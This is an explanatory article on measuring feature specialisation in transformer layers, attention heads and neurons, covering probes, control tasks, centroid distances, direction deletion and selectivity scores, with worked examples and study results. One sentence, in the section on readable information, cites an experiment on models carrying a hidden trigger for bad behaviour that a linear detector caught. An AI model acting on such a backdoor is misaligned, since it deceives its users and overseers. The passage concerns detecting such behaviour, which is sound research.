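# Measuring Feature Specialisation in the Hidden Layers and Attention Heads of Transformer Language Models

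## What layers and attention heads do, and what specialisation means

A Transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and scores every possible next piece of text. The Transformer is the dominant architecture behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the internal weights, and nobody decides in advance which part will handle plural nouns, quotation marks or computer code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards what the parts do. Much of their effort goes into determining whether a given layer, neuron or attention head has become specialised for some feature of language, and how to measure that specialisation.

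Specialisation is easy to mismeasure because "specialised" can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. Telling them apart requires a basic understanding of how a transformer works.

### From a sentence to a prediction

After "The keys to the cabinet", a good next word is "are". "Is" would be a mistake because the subject is "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet".

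The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This example assumes one token per word, so there are five tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The model also needs some information about word order, which many designs add at this point. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

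From then on each of the five positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it:

h_mid = h_in + Attention(h_in)

h_out = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

These formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the calculations but does not change the main idea. After all the layers, the stream at each position equals the original embedding plus the output of every block. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed. But whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a feature that a researcher reads at layer 20 may have come from layer 3 and passed through the layers in between unchanged.

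At the end, an unembedding matrix multiplies the stream at the last position to produce the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For "are" to score higher than "is", the stream at "cabinet" must contain information about the plural subject. That position started with the embedding of a singular noun, so attention heads must bring the information from "keys", since they are the only components that move information between positions.

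### Inside an attention head

Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the stream h at a position into shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers: a query q = W_Q h, a key k = W_K h and a value v = W_V h. The head then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j it can read:

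A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_head)

The dot product q_i · k_j is large when query and key point the same way, and d_head is the length of these short vectors. Softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so the weights A_ij are positive and sum to one. In models that generate text from left to right, j runs only up to i. The whole grid of weights is the attention pattern. What the head writes at position i is the sum of the values, weighted by the pattern and multiplied by the fourth matrix, the output weights:

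output_i = W_O (Σ_j A_ij v_j) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) h_j

Suppose that at "cabinet" a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "keys" and 0.05 on each of the other four tokens. Its output is then 0.8 times whatever the product W_O W_V extracts from "keys", plus 0.05 times what it extracts from each of the others. If the product extracts grammatical number, the head adds the information that "keys" is plural to the stream at "cabinet". The attention pattern would be the same if the product extracted the word's first letter, but the head would then add no information about number.

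An attention head does two separable jobs. The query and key weights determine where it attends. They enter the scores only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, since q_i · k_j = h_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_j, and this part is called the QK circuit. The value and output weights determine what the head writes once it attends, through the product W_O W_V, and this part is called the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues introduced these names and trace both products back to the vocabulary. A head can be narrow in where it attends and broad in what it writes, or the reverse, so describing a head as specialised is incomplete without specifying the circuit.

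The feed-forward block moves nothing between positions. It applies the same transformation to each position alone:

output = W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2

Here b_1 and b_2 are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(W_1 h + b_1) is a neuron, and a block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. For each neuron, one row of W_1 determines what makes it fire, and one column of W_2 determines what it then adds to the stream.

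Current models vary the design of these parts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) mentions Llama 3, whose attention heads share keys and values in groups, and DeepSeek-V3, which splits the feed-forward block into many "experts" and runs only some of them on each token. In both models, attention still moves information between tokens and the feed-forward block still transforms it.

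### Features, neurons and directions

From here on, a feature means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is a plural noun" or "this text is code". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that researchers use the word sometimes for the property and sometimes for the internal state that represents it. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which are the numbers a component produces on a given input.

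Even under the first usage, it is hard to say which properties count as features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input, but this admits "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture, as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a model discovers that people have not. The third, which they prefer but admit is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. None of the three is fully satisfactory, and the choice affects measurement, as the example below will show.

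The usual working assumption is that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Plenty of evidence supports this for some features, but there are known exceptions.

The neuron axes are special directions because σ acts on each neuron separately, so training somewhat favours aligning features with them. The axes of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, but mostly not what a single entry of the residual stream responds to.

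A neuron or attention head is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions or units, using overlapping directions. It is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in units, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models. Superposition across neurons forces some of them to be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

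### Three meanings of specialisation

Someone who calls a component specialised for plural nouns may mean that the feature can be read from it. Formally, the component's activation R carries information about the feature z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R) > 0

H(z) is the entropy of z, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains once R is known. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. Carrying information about a feature is a weak condition, because the embedding of "keys" carries information about plurality before the first layer, and almost everything in a network correlates slightly with almost everything else. Yetman gives the example of a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink that was in stock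 at the printing works, although no one uses the information about the ink to navigate.

A stronger claim is that the component shows selective response, meaning that it responds mainly to that feature. It is active on plural nouns, for example, and mostly inactive on other inputs. Whether a component appears selective depends on which inputs are compared. A neuron that responds mainly to plural nouns in news articles may also respond to Python brackets, which a test on news articles alone would miss. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, connect a similar idea, that a module should operate only on specific types of input, to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. They also point out that functional specialisation has no agreed measure.

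The third claim is that the component has a causal role, meaning that the model uses it for that feature. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes this from the mere presence of information and requires that the system use the information to perform its task. The standard test is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zero, an average or its output on another input, and see what changes.

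The words "for that feature" matter because a component can have a causal role unrelated to the feature. In another of Yetman's examples, a map soaks up spilled milk, and taking it away then makes a difference that has nothing to do with streets. Similarly, a component whose removal disrupts all of a model's output has a causal role, but the disruption alone does not show that the role has to do with plurals. Convincing evidence would be a change that fits the feature, such as "are" turning into "is" while the rest of the sentence stays sensible. Harding adds that the component should be able to get the feature wrong. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because an internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb, that state explains the error in a way that a passive trace of information could not.

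Selective response and causal role both require some readable information, but readable information implies neither of them, and neither implies the other. A neuron could fire only on plural nouns but have output weights of zero, so it would have no effect downstream. A model could also depend heavily on a polysemantic neuron for both plurals and brackets, in which case the neuron would have a causal role in handling plurals without responding selectively to them.

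Unlike specialisation, differentiation is about how components compare with one another. Components are differentiated when they differ, whether or not each one corresponds to a feature. Two neurons that both fire only on plural nouns are specialised but not differentiated. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) use the two terms in a similar way in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, describing heads that differentiate into distinct roles and specialise to kinds of data.

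### Two neurons, two features

Let a layer have two neurons, which may take negative values, and let there be two features: a is 1 when the word is a plural noun, and b is 1 when the text is inside quotation marks. The layer stores them as

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| b only | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| both | 1.41 | 0 |

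A linear probe recovers both features without error, since (n₁ + n₂)/√2 = a and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 = b. The layer therefore scores perfectly on the test of readable information. But neither neuron specialises, because both features change each neuron's activation by the same amount, 0.71. The only difference is that b lowers the activation of neuron 2. The neurons are still well differentiated, in that their activations are uncorrelated if a and b vary independently and equally often.

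A feature's causal role depends on what later layers read. If they read only n₁ + n₂, the model uses a but not b, even though b can be decoded exactly from the layer. Ablating neuron 1 by setting it to zero damages both features. The readout for a becomes (a − b)/2, which is half the correct signal plus contamination from b, and the readout for b becomes (b − a)/2. Removing everything along the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead eliminates a and leaves b intact, because a is aligned with that diagonal direction rather than with either neuron.

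There is no superposition here, since two features fit in two dimensions at right angles. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of layout among the ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition, and suggests why training might produce it. Training may settle on a solution that is good enough but messy, the features may be correlated in the data, or the mixture may be useful for the computation. If a later step needs the product of a and b, sums and differences are convenient because ab = (n₁² − n₂²)/2. One could then argue that a + b and a − b were the natural features all along, which would make both neurons monosemantic. Whether the neurons count as polysemantic therefore depends on which features the researcher chooses.

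### A third feature

If the same two neurons also store a feature c, "this text is code", along the direction (−1, 0), then c lowers neuron 1 by 1 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap, and the layer is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues give a formal test in the 2022 paper. If W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the representation is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. With only a and b, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is invertible, but adding c makes it a three-by-three matrix of rank two, which has no inverse.

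A ReLU can remove some of the errors this overlap causes. Suppose we read a and b as before, read c as −n₁, and pass every readout through a ReLU. When c occurs alone, the raw readouts are −0.71 for a, −0.71 for b and 1 for c, and the ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros. The readouts are exact whenever one feature occurs alone, and also when a and b occur together. They are wrong when c occurs with a or b. With a and c both present, for example, each reads 0.29 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it is uncommon when features are sparse, because features that are rarely active rarely occur together. Superposition therefore suits sparse features. It works even better in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which have room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, with overlaps far smaller than the 0.71 here.

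No linear probe can recover the exact strengths of all three features from two numbers. If a and b each have strength 0.71 and c has strength 1, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as on an input with none of them. But probes often only need to detect whether a feature is present, which is easier. A probe that outputs "plural noun" whenever (n₁ + n₂)/√2 exceeds 0.2 is correct for all eight combinations of a, b and c, even though the three features share two neurons and neuron 1 responds to all three.

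## Testing which language features a layer separates

To find out where a model distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones, researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer and compare the accuracies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect sentences and label each one, or each word in it, for the feature.
2. Run the sentences through the model, leaving its weights alone, and save the activations after every layer.
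3. For each layer, fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation vector h. It computes softmax(W h + b), with one row of W for each possible label.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on examples that it did not see during fitting.

With two labels, the classifier's prediction depends only on whether w · h + b is positive, so the boundary between the groups is flat. Researchers prefer such simple probes because a more flexible one could itself compute the feature from other information in the activations.

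The second step requires choosing which vectors to use, because a layer produces one per token. Researchers use the vector at a word to test for a property of that word, but they have to pool the vectors to test for a property of a whole sentence. Every pooling method loses information. Averaging loses some of the word order, and the last token's vector includes information about earlier tokens only if attention has moved it there.

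The split between training and test data also matters, because sentences built from the same template can end up in both sets. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed for properties such as whether a character in a story acted intentionally. They wrote many of their stories from templates covering eight types of scenario, so they trained on seven types and tested on the eighth, holding out each type in turn. With a random split, a probe could have scored well by detecting the template rather than the property.

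Probe accuracy does not measure how much information a layer contains. The model computes every activation from the text, so a layer's activations h cannot carry more information about a feature z than the text does:

I(h, z) ≤ I(text, z)

When a linear probe's accuracy rises with depth, the model has made the feature easier to extract with a flat boundary, or attention has brought the relevant information to the position the researcher probes. When accuracy falls, the information may be lost or may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

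### Distance between centroids

A second measure requires no classifier. Average the activation vectors of each group to get its centroid, then take the distance between the two centroids:

D = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

A larger distance might seem to imply better separation, but D ignores how widely each group spreads around its centroid. Consider two equally common groups that follow normal distributions along a single dimension, with means a distance d apart and the same standard deviation σ. The best boundary lies halfway between the means, and a point falls on the correct side of it with probability

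accuracy = Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2 and σ = 1, the best possible accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. With d = 6 and σ = 6, it is Φ(0.5), or 69%. The centroids are three times as far apart, and the groups are harder to tell apart.

In more than one dimension, d/σ becomes √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ), where δ is the difference between the centroids and Σ is the groups' shared covariance matrix. A small gap along a direction with little variation can therefore separate the groups better than a large gap along one with a lot of variation.

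Raw centroid distances also depend on the scale of the activations, so they are not comparable between layers or models unless they are divided by the spread. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies D by ten but leaves the best accuracy unchanged, and real models differ in scale by much more than that. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

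### Idioms in two small models

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) used both measures to look for the difference between conventional and idiomatic sentences. They compared Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, open models from Meta and Google with about a billion parameters each. They used 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet".

They averaged the token vectors of each sentence at each layer, giving 2,048 numbers per sentence for Llama and 1,152 for Gemma. They then used principal component analysis to select the 15 dimensions per layer that contributed most to the variation across all 40 sentences. On these 15 numbers they trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the sentences and testing on the remaining fifth until each fifth had been tested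 once.

Accuracy followed opposite trends in the two models. Llama's rose sharply from the early to the middle layers and peaked at 0.975 between layers 12 and 16. Gemma's was highest, at 0.85, at layer 0, the input embeddings, and declined unevenly to near chance at the end. Gemma's centroid distance, however, grew until layer 25 before collapsing at the final layer. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that the two models organise linguistic information in fundamentally different ways, and that Gemma's deeper layers encode the distinction in an increasingly nonlinear form.

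Forty sentences are too few to support this. Each sentence counts for 2.5 percentage points, so Llama's peak is 39 correct answers out of 40 and Gemma's is 34. If the 40 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 87% to nearly 100% for Llama and from 71% to 93% for Gemma, which overlap. The trends with depth involve more measurements than the peaks, but every layer's score comes from the same 40 sentences, so a few unusual ones could shift a whole curve.

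The claim about nonlinear encoding is also untested, since the study used only linear probes. The formula above predicts that distance can grow while accuracy falls, as in Gemma, if the spread within each group grows faster than the gap between the groups. Bollepally and colleagues themselves mention high variance as a possible cause.

A bigger problem is that the two groups contain different words. At layer 0, no attention head has yet moved information between tokens, so the average vector is just an average of word embeddings and cannot reflect the figurative meaning of "bite the bullet". Gemma's best score is at this layer, so it must come from vocabulary. The study has no baseline that uses words alone, but Gemma's layer 0 is close to one, and none of Gemma's later layers beat it. A permutation test, in which the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained, confirmed that the peak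 accuracies were above chance, but a difference in vocabulary would also produce above-chance accuracy.

Llama's rise with depth is more interesting because it shows a change between the early and middle layers. Attributing that change to idiomatic meaning would require sentences that use the same words literally and idiomatically, such as "he kicked the bucket across the yard" and "he kicked the bucket last year".

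The choice of 15 dimensions adds another uncertainty. The researchers had to reduce the number of dimensions, because with 40 points in 1,152 dimensions a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling of the training data. But single entries of the residual stream have no special status, and the ones that vary most may not be the ones that distinguish idioms. In Gemma, the selected set also changed a lot from layer to layer, so some of Gemma's decline may reflect which dimensions the researchers kept.

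### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

A probe can score well by memorising the label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to the label "verb". Such a probe only has to identify the word, so it can succeed even if the layer represents nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. No linguistic knowledge helps with this task, and the only way to succeed is to memorise the label of each word. They then define the selectivity of the probe as

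probe selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, in ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. They used both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries.

| ELMo layer and probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
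| Layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 1, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On real labels the four results are almost the same. The control labels show that the large probe could memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which would help a probe predict both the real and control labels.

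That explanation implies that control accuracy depends partly on the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirms this by showing that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when a model with random weights replaces a trained one. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by losing information about word identity, without representing grammar any better.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They agree that probes need a control and dispute only how to build it.

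A probe's accuracy can also be compared with its accuracy on an untrained model. A transformer with random weights still gives different words different vectors, and its attention heads still mix in some information from neighbouring words, so a probe can learn a good deal from it. Only accuracy above this baseline reflects what the model learned in training. Barez and colleagues recommend this baseline along with the simplest probe that works. They also describe a method that scores probes by description length, which gives a layer a better score when a feature is easy to extract, rather than merely possible.

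Neither control catches a difference in the texts themselves, as in the idiom data. Training a classifier on surface properties of the text can reveal such a difference. Braun (2026) used this check in *Excess Separability* for probes that try to detect whether a model saw a text during training. In WikiMIA, a popular test set for these probes, the texts labelled as seen are older than those labelled as unseen. A classifier based on surface features such as character sequences, length and punctuation reached an accuracy of about 0.855 there. On texts from the training and validation parts of a single corpus, where the two groups should be alike, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

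Braun also examined how such surface differences appear across layers by splitting texts that the model had not seen into two groups that differed on the surface, then training probes to tell them apart. In two small Pythia models, probe accuracy on the WikiMIA texts rose steeply to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, varying by 12.6 points in one model and 29.1 in the other. An uncontrolled difference in wording can therefore produce the same middle-layer peak that researchers often take as evidence that a model processes a feature there.

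Subtracting a surface baseline's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives when the baseline uses many surface measurements. In Braun's simulations, which contained no memorisation to detect, the baseline classifier scored 0.652 with 96 measurements and only 0.570 with 1,200, because the useful pattern is harder to estimate among more inputs. A test based on the difference between probe and baseline then gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 measurements and 98.8% of the time with 1,200.

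### What changes with depth

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) made the best-known claim about layers. It reported that information for the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline appears in the same order across the layers of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Before neural networks became standard, language-processing software often used a series of programs to tag parts of speech, then parse the sentence, and later identify names, work out who did what to whom, and link pronouns to their referents.

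Tenney and colleagues located each step in two ways. One let a probe learn a weighted mixture of all layers and recorded where the weight was centred. The other gave probes access to more and more layers and recorded the improvement Δ_ℓ from adding layer ℓ. The expected layer is then

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

The expected layer is an average, so it can be misleading. If half of the improvement comes at layer 2 and half at layer 10, the expected layer is 6, even though layer 6 adds no improvement. Tenney and colleagues noticed that BERT often departs from the order from low-level to high-level features on individual sentences, with low-level predictions changing when higher-level information resolves an ambiguity.

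Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their own probe, which also took account of token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those associated with depth. They doubt that layer depth is the right way to explain BERT.

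Later work on larger models supports a looser version of the idea. Li and Subramani probed 25 models in six languages for a word's lexeme, the dictionary word behind it ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, but accuracy declined with depth. The decline was steepest in Turkish, where average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 in English at every depth, so deeper layers kept this basic grammatical information rather than replacing it with something more abstract.

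Probe selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes. Li and Subramani take the low selectivity for lexemes to mean that surface correlations drive the high accuracy on them. But the control task may be a poor match for lexemes. A word's form almost always determines its lexeme, so the real task is a lookup from words to labels, just like the control. A probe on a layer that stored every word's identity perfectly would score near 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity would be near zero. Inflection is different because "walked" and "jumped" share a pattern that a probe can generalise.

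They also compared the residual stream with what the attention heads write to it. In middle layers, probes identified the lexeme with accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9 from the stream and only 0.2 to 0.4 from the attention outputs. This is expected because the stream retains what earlier layers wrote. Most layer-by-layer curves come from the stream, so they show what is available at a given depth, not what that layer contributed.

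Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They matched each of about 2,000 short English sentences with another that had the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also produced a paraphrase of each original. They then measured how much matched sentences shared the same neighbours in activation space, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the nearest neighbours coincide).

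Syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer, while similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle. The choice of pooling had a large effect. The researchers got the syntactic scores above 0.7 by concatenating the vectors of the last six tokens. When they averaged the tokens instead, syntactic similarity dropped at every layer and paraphrase similarity rose, so using only averages would have underestimated syntax throughout the network.

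To test whether syntax and meaning were separable, the researchers computed two centroids for each sentence. They averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence to get a syntax centroid, and the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages to get a meaning centroid. They then removed the component of each sentence's vector along one of these centroids and ran two tests. One measured how well a linear probe identified the part-of-speech sequence, and the other measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the sentence's three closest matches. The table gives the best score from any layer.

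| Component removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Random syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Random meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Syntax and meaning separate well by these tests, but less well on the neighbour measure, because removing the syntax centroid clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. The two centroids also accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in those layers, so they leave out much of what the model represents about these sentences.

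Probes can detect some features very early in a model. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes on six models, with 268 layers in total, to tell whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German. Average accuracy was 18% to 20% at layer 0, which is about chance, and 93% to nearly 100% after the first transformer block. Averaged over all layers, each model's accuracy was between 85.5% and 96.2%, although the paper's introduction gives an overall figure of 99.8%.

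Kim and Lee interpret the jump as a sudden reorganisation in which the first block separates the languages. A simpler explanation is that they read only the final token. At layer 0 that token's vector contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so the probe cannot tell the languages apart if most sentences end the same way. The results for OpenMath2-8B fit this explanation. Layer-0 accuracy was 20% for English, 40% for French and German, and zero for Spanish and Chinese, as would happen if the probe gave every sentence the same answer within each of five training runs. After one block, attention has brought in information from the other words. Averaging over all tokens would probably have revealed the language at layer 0, because the words themselves differ between languages.

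### Readable information that the model may not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a feature is available, not that the model uses it. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, a probe could recover b exactly, but b had no effect on later layers that used only n₁ + n₂. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses.

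For some purposes, such as monitoring, a reliable signal is enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others (2024) on models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in which a simple linear detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. But claiming that a layer is causally specialised for a feature requires an intervention.

One option is to push the activations along the probe's direction. Li and Subramani did this for inflection, for example by moving "jumped" towards the "-ing" forms. The category their probe predicted usually flipped, but this does not establish that the model's own output would have changed. Yu and colleagues measured the model's judgments of responsibility and blame. They compared the effect of each probe direction with the effects of a random direction and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

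The other common option is to delete the direction. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Researchers have read a large drop as evidence that the model needs the feature and no drop as evidence that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion does not remove the feature. Suppose the activations contain the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the model reads the first copy, its performance collapses, and if it reads the second, nothing happens. The feature is present in both cases.

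Jiang tested this on small transformers and several other architectures, using artificial tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, or how deeply brackets are nested. After he deleted one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, even though the new probe was as accurate as the original.

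A more thorough method repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe does better than chance or the budget runs out. Elazar and colleagues used this method in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. Jiang added a comparison with random subspaces of the same size, because deleting a hundred arbitrary directions can also do damage. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one involving permutations, the models depended heavily on information that had looked unused in the single-direction test. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of their accuracy, but deleting the whole subspace removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine out of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random subspaces removed at most 3.9%.

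One training run of Mamba, an architecture that uses a recurrent state in place of attention, was a clear exception. Removing 23 directions reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but the model still solved the task. Either the task did not require the information at that layer, or the model had a nonlinear copy that no linear probe could find. Larger models are harder to test because they store the same information more redundantly. In pretrained models with 130 to 160 million parameters, Jiang often reached his limit of 256 removed directions before the probe fell to chance.

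The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where deleting the probe's direction most harms the model. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, on the bracket task. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where task accuracy fell by 30 points on average, with wide variation between runs. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, at 99%, but deleting its direction there lowered task accuracy by less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19.

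## Scoring how selective a single neuron or learned feature is

A probe combines all of a layer's activations, so it can succeed even if no single neuron responds mainly to the feature. Testing whether one does requires a score for each neuron alone. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) note in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is still no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity, even for units trained to have it. The scores below are all meant to measure selective response, but they require different inputs, and a unit can do well on one and badly on another.

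### Cohen's d, separability and kurtosis

Cohen's d compares a unit's activations on two groups of inputs:

d = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ_pooled

Here μ_A and μ_B are the group means and σ_pooled is the within-group standard deviation. Suppose a neuron's activations are 4, 5 and 6 on three plural nouns and 1, 2 and 3 on three singular nouns. The means are 5 and 2 and each group has a standard deviation of 1, so d = 3. The formula for a probe's best accuracy uses the same ratio of gap to spread. For normally distributed activations, it gives Φ(1.5), or 93%.

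If the neuron's activation on Python brackets were 7, Cohen's d would still be 3, because it compares only the two groups that the researcher chose, and brackets are in neither. It also fails to detect differences that don't affect the group means. For example, d could be zero for a neuron that activates strongly on half of all plural nouns and has equally large negative activations on the other half.

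Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, proposed a score that handles any number of concepts and compares whole distributions. It takes a unit's activations on inputs labelled with k concepts. If f_i is the distribution of activations on concept i, and M is the average of the k distributions, then

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_i)

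separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

H is entropy, and JSD is Jensen-Shannon divergence. The separability is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap.

JSD equals the mutual information between the activation and the concept when the concepts are equally common. It therefore measures how much information a single unit's activation carries about the concept, which is not quite the same as selectivity. With four concepts, a neuron whose activation is always 1 on nouns, 2 on verbs, 3 on adjectives and 4 on adverbs gets the maximum score of 1, although it responds to all four. A neuron that singles out nouns, with an activation of 4 on nouns and 1 on everything else, gets only 0.64.

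The kurtosis of a neuron's vocabulary projection requires no text at all, only the model's weights. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives a number z for each token in the vocabulary, which approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit. Then

excess kurtosis = mean of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the vocabulary. A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of zero. A high value means that the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

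*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested this score on neurons that earlier work had found to promote a single concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

Kurtosis does not measure whether the affected tokens are related. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a neuron that raises ten tokens by the same amount and does not change the others has an excess kurtosis of 95, whether those ten are all plural nouns or five are plural nouns and five are brackets. A neuron that raises twenty plural nouns scores only 45, so a polysemantic neuron can score higher than a monosemantic one. When researchers apply the score to output weights, it also does not measure what makes the neuron fire. It suits early layers less well, since later layers may process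 the early neurons' output further before it affects any token.

### Selectivity in larger models

Kurtosis takes little enough compute to calculate for every neuron in a large model. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used it to study how selectivity changes with model size in four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They first looked for what they call Rosetta neurons, which recur in independently trained models. They ran pairs of models on the same 10 million or so tokens and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation.

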